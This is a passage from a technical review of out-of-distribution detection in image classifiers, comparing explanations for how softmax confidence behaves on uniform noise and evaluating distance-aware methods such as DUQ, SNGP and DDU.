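For garments, the necessary figures are in *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026), which gives the mean pixel value of Fashion-MNIST as 0.286 and the standard deviation as 0.353. The average square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, or 0.206, and the typical length is

√(784 × 0.206) ≈ 12.7

A typical noise image is only about 1.3 times as long as a typical garment image, and some bright coats and pullovers are probably longer than the noise. Engineers often standardise the pixels first, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This almost removes the difference, giving a typical garment a length of 28.0 and a typical noise image a length of 28.5.

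The longest valid image is all white. Before standardisation, it is √3 (about 1.73) times as long as uniform noise, whatever the image size. For SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence was at least 8.1, so a typical noise image reached that confidence only at a length that no valid image can have. Only the MNIST factor of 1.5 is below the limit, but a third of the scaled-up pixel values were still above the valid maximum of 1.

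Even in an outermost region, where the gap grows at a constant rate, it can still be small at a given point. In the two-class example, confidence was only 73% at a = 4, well inside the outermost region. The network could therefore have low confidence on uniform noise even if the noise already lies in such a region. It might, since Xu and colleagues found that networks become linear a short distance from the data.

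The detection results also suggest that greater length doesn't make ordinary classifiers more confident within the normal pixel range. If it did, uniform noise should usually get higher confidence than garments, but in Meinke and Hein's experiments it got lower confidence in 96.9% of pairs. The result was similar for MNIST digits, which are shorter than garments. Their pixel statistics (mean 0.131, standard deviation 0.308) give a typical length of 9.4, so noise is 1.7 times as long as a digit, yet the AUROC was 95.2%, barely lower than for Fashion-MNIST. The theorem explains why classifiers accept unscaled images, but not why some of them accept uniform noise and others reject it.

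### Networks the theorem does not cover

According to *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), researchers often overstate these results in two ways. One is to treat the argument from linear regions and the proof by Xu and colleagues as the same claim. The argument from linear regions concerns which functions a ReLU network can represent, whereas the proof concerns which function a particular kind of training produces. The two agree here, but neither establishes the other.

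The other mistake is to assume that results about ReLU carry over to smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many transformers use. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether they do. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. Its output grew in both directions, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, even though a single GELU unit grows almost linearly for large positive inputs and is almost zero for large negative ones. In a further test, 14 of 15 networks behaved the same way. GELU networks thus seem to share the growth that the theorem relies on, although the evidence comes from networks with one input and one hidden layer and is not a proof. Sigmoid units, by contrast, level off at both ends, so their outputs stay bounded.

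The argument can also fail when a network uses normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activations for each input separately, so the logits computed from them stay bounded however large the input is, as Rashid and colleagues note. Most transformers contain such layers, so the theorem does not apply to them. Rescaling the input itself has a similar effect. *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* describes a classifier that receives every image at a fixed length, so doubling an already huge input would hardly change what reaches the classifier. Neither step guarantees low confidence, because a bounded logit gap can still be large. With two classes, a gap of 9 gives 99.99% confidence.

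Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim of unbounded growth to networks that predict quantities and have no normalisation. They also cite experiments on convolutional networks and transformers in which the outputs instead moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data.

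## The second explanation: deep networks lose the signal, and errors come from overlapping features

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments in which outputs moved towards a constant. On unfamiliar inputs with many dimensions, such as images, a network's output tends to drift towards the best guess possible without seeing the input. The paper therefore disputes the common view that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. For a Fashion-MNIST classifier, the best guess gives every class the same probability, so a detector should have little trouble rejecting noise.

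### The best constant guess

Suppose a network had to give the same output f for every input. Kang and colleagues call the best such output the optimal constant solution:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ are their labels and L is the training loss. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y for an example whose true class y gets probability p_y. If class k makes up a share q_k of the training data, a constant guess that gives each class k probability p_k has an average loss of −Σ q_k log p_k, which is smallest when every p_k equals q_k. Each Fashion-MNIST class makes up 10% of the data, so the best constant guess is 10% for each class, which gives the lowest softmax confidence a ten-class classifier can have.

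The guess is sometimes a high-confidence one. If 95% of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, the best constant guess is 95% "healthy", and a network that fell back on it would give noise that same prediction.

Networks that predict quantities also have a constant guess. With squared error, it is the average training label. For networks that predict a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels.

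### Tests on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and trained a small transformer, DistilBERT, on Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on shifted versions of the same tasks, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly.

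The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the predictions were to the best constant guess. The trend held for cross-entropy, squared error and the loss for predicting a mean and a variance. The predicted variances grew on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if predictions approach the best constant guess. Shrinking outputs would also give near-equal class probabilities, because the logits would be near zero, but they would not explain the larger variances.

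Most of these shifts are mild by the standards of far-OOD detection. A sketch of a dog still shows a dog, and the noisy CIFAR-10 images are photographs with noise added. The trend would have to continue well beyond most of the test sets to apply to pure noise. The Amazon result is also weak evidence, because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify, shifted or not.

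Kang and colleagues used this drift in a second experiment. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for any class's reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift to that value should decline, because declining earns 0. The network declined more often as they added more noise to the photographs.

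### How the signal shrinks

Each layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a list of constants b, the biases. Wφ is large only if φ points in directions that W responds to. Kang and colleagues observed that training concentrates both the weights and the features of training images in the same few directions. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, and W largely discards that part. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further.

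The effect compounds across layers. If each layer preserves 70% as much of an unfamiliar image's signal as it does of a familiar one's, the unfamiliar image has 24% as much signal after four layers. The biases don't depend on the image, so they increasingly determine the output as the signal fades.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on a four-layer MNIST network with rotated digits and on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with noisy photographs:

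- The average squared length of Wφ, relative to its value for training images, fell in the later layers as they increased the rotation or noise.
- A smaller share of each feature vector lay along the main directions of the next layer's weights.
- When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases remained, the output was close to the best constant guess.

They found the same pattern in a 50-layer ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

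Kang and colleagues mathematically analysed a simpler case, a two-class ReLU network without biases and with inputs of length at most 1. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent with very small steps favours solutions with small weights. Building on this, they proved that in deep, wide networks each weight matrix comes close to having rank one, so it responds to almost only one direction. If the average OOD input has little signal along that direction in even one layer, the final output must be small. They didn't prove that OOD inputs lack this signal, but they consider it likely because training never optimises the weights for such inputs, and their measurements are consistent with it.

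They also proved that a single bias added to the last layer depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the best constant guess if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

### Inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues report one exception, adversarial inputs. They altered MNIST digits in the direction that raised the classifier's loss, and the altered images had larger features than the originals in every layer. The predictions moved away from the constant guess, even though the images were less like the training data. This is unsurprising if signal strength depends on alignment with the weights, because an attacker can search for inputs that align well.

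The other exception involved ordinary noise. Kang and colleagues tested a network that predicted age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the photographs, its predictions drifted towards the constant guess. But when they added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the features grew and the predicted ages rose away from the constant guess as the noise increased. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

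That exception matters more than the adversarial one for uniform noise. Uniform noise varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so a network whose task rewards attention to fine texture might respond strongly to it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet say which inputs will cause the drift.

### From weak features to low confidence

For detection to work, the last layer also has to turn weak features into low class probabilities. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) studied how this happens. It set out to explain why softmax confidence typically reached an AUROC of 75% to 99% in published tests, even though researchers often described it as useless far from the training data.

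The last layer has one weight vector wₖ for each class. Ignoring the bias, the logit for class k is

wₖ · h = |wₖ| · |h| · cos θₖ

where |h| is the length of the feature vector h and θₖ is its angle to wₖ. Confidence therefore depends on how strong the features are and how well they match one class rather than the others.

Pearce and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training loss is lowest when all the weight vectors have the same length and spread out evenly. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Trained networks came reasonably close to this, although the weight vectors of related ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in more similar directions.

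Unevenly spread weight vectors can raise confidence in unfamiliar features. Suppose three weight vectors point up, left and right, each with length 1. Features of length 1 that point directly right get a confidence of 66.5%. If they turn about 26 degrees downwards, they match the "right" class less well, but confidence rises to 70.0% because their match with the "up" class falls by more. With evenly spread weights, turning features away from the best-matching class lowers confidence. Pearce and colleagues proved this for two or three classes and gave an approximate argument for large numbers of classes.

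They tested the effect by fixing the last layer's weights and training the rest of a small network on three classes of MNIST digits. They used Fashion-MNIST images as the OOD data. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

| Last-layer weights | Test accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Fixed, "sandwich" | 99.5 | 71.6 |
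| Fixed, "stack" | 99.3 | 69.5 |
| Fixed, "lopsided" | 99.2 | 73.6 |

Poor arrangements lowered AUROC by at least 25 points while accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the arrangement matters, but ordinary training already produces a good one, so a poor arrangement can't explain why some ordinary classifiers accept noise.

### Filtering out unfamiliar images

Pearce and colleagues describe the earlier layers as a filter that passes on whatever distinguishes the training classes and removes the rest. Like Kang and colleagues, they found that OOD images tended to produce shorter feature vectors. The features also tended to combine in ways that matched no class well. Adding convolutional layers to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers improved OOD detection even after accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that depth strengthens the filter.

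They also tested the filter on random pixels. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a convolutional network on the result. Then they drew about 100 million random images from the 2⁸¹ possible ones and, for each digit, kept the five that the network classified most confidently as that digit. The selected images were noisy but had features resembling the digits.

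So the network's most confident mistakes on noise weren't arbitrary. But the experiment ranked noise images only against each other, so it doesn't show how a typical noise image scores relative to a real digit. A detector that accepted most of the noise could still score the most digit-like noise images highest.

### Overlap or extrapolation?

A softmax detector can fail even if the features contain enough information to reject an input. OOD features may lie far from those of every training class but still on the confident side of a decision boundary, which Pearce and colleagues call extrapolation. They may instead fall among the features of training images, which the paper calls feature overlap, and then no score that uses only the features can tell the two kinds of input apart. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained on three Fashion-MNIST classes consistently mapped handwritten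 digits to the features of ankle boots.

To find out which failure was more common, they trained 18-layer networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD data. They scored every image first by the entropy of its class probabilities, or how evenly they are spread, and then by the density of training features around its own. They counted the improvement in AUROC from the first score to the second as the loss from extrapolation, and the remaining shortfall as the loss from overlap. AUROC is in percent, and the losses are in percentage points.

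| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Pearce and colleagues concluded from the averages that overlap hurts detection more than extrapolation does. This holds for the three colour datasets, but on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation reduced AUROC more than six times as much as overlap did. For a Fashion-MNIST classifier, the features usually contained the information needed for detection, but the softmax didn't use it.

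The split is also uncertain. The extrapolation figure includes the effect of ambiguous training images, such as a shirt that could pass for a coat. These images get low confidence, which makes OOD images harder to single out and may account for part of the 9.7 points on Fashion-MNIST. The overlap figure includes any error in the density model, which would make the figure too large. But Pearce and colleagues chose the density model's settings by its detection results, so the model may look better than it would on new OOD data. None of the OOD sets was noise, so the split could be different for random pixels.

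Overlap almost disappeared when they fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its density score averaged 100.0% after rounding. They used different datasets for this test, including satellite images and photographs of flowers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

### Newer measurements of feature length

Work from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on the general rule that features shrink on OOD inputs, but *DAVIS* (2026) supports it. In that paper, most features across several architectures had a higher mean, standard deviation and maximum on ID images than on OOD images.

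Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that OOD images can have longer feature vectors than ID images in standard pretrained ImageNet models. They note that earlier evidence for shorter OOD features came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. They compared photographs rather than noise, but their result shows that even natural OOD images don't always produce a weaker signal.

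Short features lower softmax confidence, but they made the Mahalanobis detector treat an image as more familiar in many of the models that Müller and Hein examined. A very short feature vector can't be as far from every class mean as a long one can. When Müller and Hein shortened the features of OOD images in one of these models, the Mahalanobis detector missed more of those images.

Black or single-colour frames often pass a Mahalanobis detector because they activate the network only weakly. Dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the distance improved detection in 41 of 44 ImageNet models. The same loss of signal can therefore make one detector more accurate and another less accurate.

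The usefulness of feature length also depends on the training data. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detection on CIFAR-10 worked best when the method removed most of the information about feature length, while detection on ImageNet worked better when the method kept much of it. If unfamiliar images reliably had short features, removing this information should have hurt detection on both datasets.

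### Where the two explanations part

The distance theorem and the drift towards a constant guess don't contradict each other, because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by ever larger numbers. Pearce and colleagues use "far" for unfamiliar images whose pixels stay within the normal range. They also question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as OOD, since it still has the shape of a digit.

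Rocha and colleagues also conclude that both results are correct in their own settings, though not all of their reasons apply to classifiers. For example, they correctly note that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit, but the theorem only requires one probability to approach 1.

They also point to normalisation layers, which do matter for very large inputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer-normalisation step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however distant the input. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. The paper's experiments with small networks trained on simple curves showed the same pattern. But Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks without normalisation, so normalisation can't be the main reason for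 the drift.

A ReLU network without biases shows how both results can hold at once. Doubling its input doubles its features, so |h| doubles and the angles stay the same. Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect on confidence in a simplified formula:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−|h| · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here θ is the angle to the best-matching class. The formula depends on evenly spread weights and on all the other classes matching equally badly, so it somewhat overstates confidence when θ is large. With ten classes and invented feature values, it gives:

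| Input | Feature length | cos θ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment | 8 | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| Uniform noise | 4 | 0.4 | 46% |
| The same noise, multiplied by 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 87% |
| The same noise, multiplied by 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 99.7% |

The noise starts with a weak signal that matches no class well, as Kang and Pearce describe. Multiplying the noise makes up for the weak signal, and beyond a factor of about 4.3 the noise gets higher confidence than the garment. This case doesn't arise if a detector only receives valid images.

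The theorem doesn't cover uniform noise at ordinary brightness, but if the network drifts towards a constant guess, its confidence on that noise should be low. The Fashion-MNIST results fit this, since softmax confidence was lower on noise than on nearly all the garments. The drift may still be incomplete. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network had an average confidence of 83% on uniform noise, while the best constant guess would have a confidence of about 10%.

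Other results fit neither explanation. Hein and colleagues enlarged noise images and clipped them back to the valid range. The theorem doesn't cover these clipped images, and the drift wrongly implies low confidence on them. The two explanations also don't account for the trouble their CIFAR-10 classifier had with smoothed noise, or for the large differences between optimisers.

The hardest case to explain is Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, which was usually more confident about Gaussian noise than about real photographs. Perhaps it responded strongly to rough texture, as the age-prediction network seems to have done. Measuring the length of its feature vectors on noise would test that. Feature overlap alone is a less likely cause, because if the features of noise only mixed with those of photographs, noise should score about as high as photographs, not consistently higher.

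## The third explanation: classifiers never learn what marks an input as foreign

Pearce and colleagues' network, which classified three kinds of garment, represented handwritten digits with the features of ankle boots. Li and colleagues argue that such mistakes are to be expected, because training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart but not for learning how all of them differ from everything else. If pointed ears are enough to separate cats from dogs, a classifier may confidently label an aeroplane with pointed wings as a cat, even though the two look nothing alike.

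If this is right, the usual detection scores measure the wrong thing. Softmax confidence reflects how certain the classifier is about which of its labels fits, and the Mahalanobis score reflects how unusual the features are. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different source. For example, an ImageNet photograph of a desk with a lamp has an uncertain label but is still ID. Li and colleagues tested how well scores based on the logits distinguish ID photographs that fit several labels from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from a larger version of ImageNet that show none of the 1,000 standard classes. The AUROC was only about 60%.

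The opposite mistake is to accept an OOD image because its label seems certain. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

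Dogs and cats look alike, so that is a near-OOD failure. In a second example, closer to the far-OOD case, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

### What the features contain

To find out how much of the error came from feature overlap, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to distinguish ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which a deployed detector doesn't have. They did this for four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two vision transformers) with three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, texture photographs and nature photographs.

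Even the oracle made errors on the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no feature-based detector can avoid. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear. If ID features surrounded a cluster of OOD features, a linear classifier could not separate the two, but a distance-based score might.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant feature directions. Suppose, for example, that an image has 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1 on ID data, and that OOD images differ from ID images only by a shift of 5 in one feature. The squared distance of an ID image from the mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds 25 to that average, less than one standard deviation, so the AUROC is only about 71%. A detector that used only the shifted feature would have an AUROC above 99.9%.

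Li and colleagues measured this loss with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to ID and OOD features together, kept between 32 and 256 directions, and chose the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions depended on the OOD set, so engineers can't choose them in advance. The 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and nature photographs.

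*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings that included documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples reached AUROCs of 87% to 100% and outperformed every detector without them. For posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88%, while the detectors scored 51% to 60%.

The same work began with a warning about test design. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, far below chance, because its training data included memos as a class, which the benchmark had relabelled as OOD. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%. This kind of mistake can't easily explain poor results on noise, since random pixels don't end up in a training set by accident.

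### Outlier exposure, ensembles and larger models

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies. One of them, outlier exposure, improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most OOD sets but not of MNIST digits. They suggest that this is because digits differ too much from natural images. Of their outlier-exposure results, this one is the most relevant to far-OOD inputs. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted versions of the CIFAR-10 classes, which the network should have recognised.

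Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar limit. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines.

Li and colleagues argue against ensembles and Bayesian methods because these measure uncertainty about which network is right. With unlimited ID data, that uncertainty should disappear, although OOD inputs would still exist. To test this, they used a Bayesian last layer on fixed features from an ImageNet network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary network.

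This experiment favours their argument because, with fixed features and a linear last layer, enough data determines a single set of weights. In a full deep network, even unlimited ID data determines only the outputs on ID inputs, and networks that agree there can still disagree about noise. Ensembles also did better in a newer test with ImageNet classifiers. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found that a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting textures and nature photographs. Posterior Network, which had rejected nearly all unscaled images in Charpentier and colleagues' tests, was among the worst methods in this one.

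Larger models do better but still make many errors. With softmax confidence, an 18-layer ResNet accepted 71% of the texture photographs at the 95% threshold, and a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet data accepted 48%. Even that model's features lacked the information to separate some ImageNet-OOD photographs from ID ones, which lowered its AUROC by more than 5 points. Some of the apparent benefit of scale also arises because the pretraining data for a few of the best models included the OOD images.

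Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on ID data has no easy fix. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) nevertheless improved detection considerably without using OOD data. They observe that an image labelled "dog" should also score fairly high on "wolf" and "coyote", so an odd ranking of the other classes suggests an OOD image. They train one network normally, then train a second to reproduce both the first one's probabilities and its ranking of the classes. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved FPR95 for both near-OOD and far-OOD images compared with ordinary training. The ID labels evidently contain more useful information than ordinary training extracts, though the method still doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar kind of input will be detected.

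### How far the argument applies to noise

Li and colleagues did not test pure noise; their closest case is a group of striped textures, which usually show a pattern and no recognisable object. Every logit-based score they tried did about as well as guessing on these images, and the networks were often very confident about them. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' early finding that regular patterns fooled an ImageNet network more easily than static did.

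Uniform noise is often much easier to detect. In Meinke and Hein's comparison, the Mahalanobis detector ranked it below the great majority of ID images on all five datasets. The classifiers had therefore kept information that separates noise from photographs, though they weren't trained to. The last layer might still have lost some of this information, since the Mahalanobis score can draw on several layers. The classifiers probably kept it because edges and textures help to distinguish the training classes, and noise activates unusual combinations of the units that respond to these features.

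The argument shows that ordinary training does not ensure that detectors reject noise, but not that they will usually accept it. Whether a detector rejected noise would depend on which features its network happened to learn. That could explain why Abdelzad and colleagues' results on noise changed so much with the optimiser. The explanation is also hard to test, because it is compatible with a classifier that rejects all noise and with one that accepts all of it.

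### Feature collapse in a four-pixel example

A more specific version of the explanation is easier to check. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, use the term "feature collapse" for the mapping of OOD inputs to the features of ID inputs. It can happen in a single linear step. Take images of only four pixels, in which coats are evenly bright and sandals evenly dim:

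| Image | Pixels | Sum | Alternating sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sandal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The alternating sum adds the first and third pixels and subtracts the second and fourth. A network whose only feature is the ordinary sum classifies coats and sandals perfectly. But it gives the noise the same feature value as the coat, so no score computed from that feature can distinguish the two. In the original pixels, the noise is 0.71 from the coat, almost as far as the sandal is (0.80).

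The alternating sum would reveal the noise, but it is zero for both garments, so it doesn't help classify them and training doesn't favor keeping it. Accuracy doesn't show whether the network has kept it, either. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with two-dimensional toy data by comparing networks with the same accuracy, one of which had collapsed features.

Keeping the alternating sum isn't enough, because a softmax layer could give it a weight of zero and still classify the noise with the same confidence. The detector also needs a score that falls when features move away from those of the training data.

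Discarding a direction is sometimes reasonable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a task in which the label depends only on the sign of the first of two measurements, and both are normally around 0. An input of (1, 1000) then gets a confident label. A detector should flag this input if the second measurement is a medical value, but can reasonably ignore that measurement if it is the temperature on a distant planet, even though the training labels are the same in both cases.

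### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

One remedy is to force the network to keep different inputs apart. The requirement is that, for any two inputs x and x′,

c₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ c₂ · ‖x − x′‖

where f gives the features and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A function that meets both limits is called bi-Lipschitz. The upper limit keeps small changes to an image from having large effects, and the lower limit rules out collapse. The ordinary sum in the four-pixel example has an upper constant of 2, but it fails the lower limit because it moves the noise and the coat to the same point.

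**DUQ**, or deterministic uncertainty quantification, is van Amersfoort and colleagues' method. It replaces the softmax with distances to one centroid e_c per class, which is a running average of that class's transformed features. The score for an image with features h is

max over c of exp( −‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

where W_c is a learned matrix for class c, n is the length of the centroid and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at a centroid and close to 0 far from all of them. Very large inputs should therefore get low scores, provided their transformed features keep growing, whereas Hein and colleagues' theorem makes a softmax network certain about them.

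To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a penalty when the sum of the class scores changes too quickly or too slowly as the pixels change. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit they can't fully explain why this helps. The penalty only ensures that the network is sensitive in the direction of steepest change, so it can still ignore every other direction. In the four-pixel example, a network could avoid the penalty by responding to brightness while ignoring the alternation.

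They trained DUQ on Fashion-MNIST and used handwritten digits as the OOD data. The AUROC values are in percent:

| Model | AUROC on digits |
|---|---|
| Softmax network | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 86.1 |
| DUQ, no penalty | 94.8 |
| DUQ, penalty weight 0.05 | 95.5 |
| DUQ, penalty weight 1 | 93.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the distance-based output. The best penalty added 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between runs, and a strong penalty made detection worse. The softmax baseline was also weak, since Meinke and Hein's larger softmax network did better than any of these models on the same two datasets. The penalty helped CIFAR-10 networks more, raising the AUROC on house numbers from 86.1% to 92.7%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did not test DUQ on noise images.

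**SNGP**, or spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, enforces the limits through the architecture. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes two changes to an ordinary network. The first is spectral normalisation, which scales down each weight matrix so that it can't stretch distances by more than a set factor. This doesn't prevent collapse by itself, because halving the sum in the four-pixel example still leaves the noise and the coat at the same point.

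The protection comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block computes x + g(x), and g multiplies distances by at most L, where L is less than 1, the block can't shrink any distance below 1 − L times its original value. With L = 0.5, each block preserves at least half of every distance. After eight blocks, though, only 0.4% of the original distance is guaranteed to remain, so the guarantee is weak even if real networks preserve much more.

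SNGP's second change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose predictions become less certain away from the training data. It passes the features through fixed random weights and a cosine, which gives a list of numbers φ(x). As *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes it, each logit then has a variance of

φ(x)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ(x)

where Ψ holds the corresponding lists for the training images and I is the identity matrix. Suppose φ(x) has length 1. If 1,000 training images have the same φ, the variance is 1/1,001. If φ(x) is at right angles to those of all the training images, the variance is 1. SNGP shrinks the logits when the variance is high, which makes the class probabilities more even. The cosines also lie between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit as they do in an ordinary ReLU network.

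Liu, Padhy and colleagues tested each change separately on two interlocking crescents of points. With only spectral normalisation, the network had better features but remained confident far from the data. With only the new last layer, it was still confident near a group of OOD points, because the features had collapsed. The network became less confident away from the crescents only when they combined the two changes.

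They also prove that, in the worst case, the best prediction for an input known to be OOD gives every class the same probability. For an input of unknown origin, the best prediction mixes this uniform prediction with the classifier's usual output, weighted by the probability that the input is ID. The result assumes that one can estimate this probability well, which Li and colleagues doubt. SNGP uses distance from the training data in place of this probability.

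**DDU**, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), keeps the ordinary softmax for classification. It trains a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits a separate bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. An input is suspicious if its features have low density under these distributions. This is close to a Mahalanobis detector on last-layer features. The main difference is the constraint on the network, which is meant to keep OOD inputs from collapsing onto ID ones.

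### Does preserving distances help?

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the constraints are responsible for the good results. If so, stronger constraints should improve detection, at least up to a point. They varied the strength of the constraints in DUQ, SNGP and DDU on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found that stronger constraints did not consistently improve OOD detection. Stronger constraints also did not clearly improve how well the uncertainty scores picked out misclassified images.

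Their explanation is that the constraints preserve pixel-by-pixel distance, which is a poor measure of how similar two images are. The Fashion-MNIST statistics given earlier support this. The typical distance between a uniform noise image and a garment is about 14.1. For two randomly chosen garments it can be as high as 14.0, depending on how much their shapes overlap. So even preserving distances perfectly wouldn't necessarily make noise stand out from garments in general. It should help more if the detector compares an image with the closest training images, since a garment is usually close to some others in its class.

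But the Fashion-MNIST experiment is not a fair test of SNGP and DDU. Postels and colleagues used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers, which discards at least 684 directions no matter how strong the constraint is. DUQ's own Fashion-MNIST network has a milder version of this problem, because it reduces each image to 256 features. A network that reduces its input to fewer dimensions can't preserve the distances between all possible images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried reversible networks, which lose no information, but couldn't get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from them.

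On CIFAR-10, Postels and colleagues used a 50-layer ResNet, which suits spectral normalisation better. The table gives average AUROCs over five runs, in percent:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5 | 82.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| DUQ | 84.3 | 76.6 |
| SNGP | 92.5 | 86.1 |
| DDU | 66.3 | 63.8 |

SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, so the large gap between them must have another cause, probably the output. DDU's poor result may be specific to this set-up, since it reached 89.6% on house numbers in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022). In the same paper, DUQ didn't train properly on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

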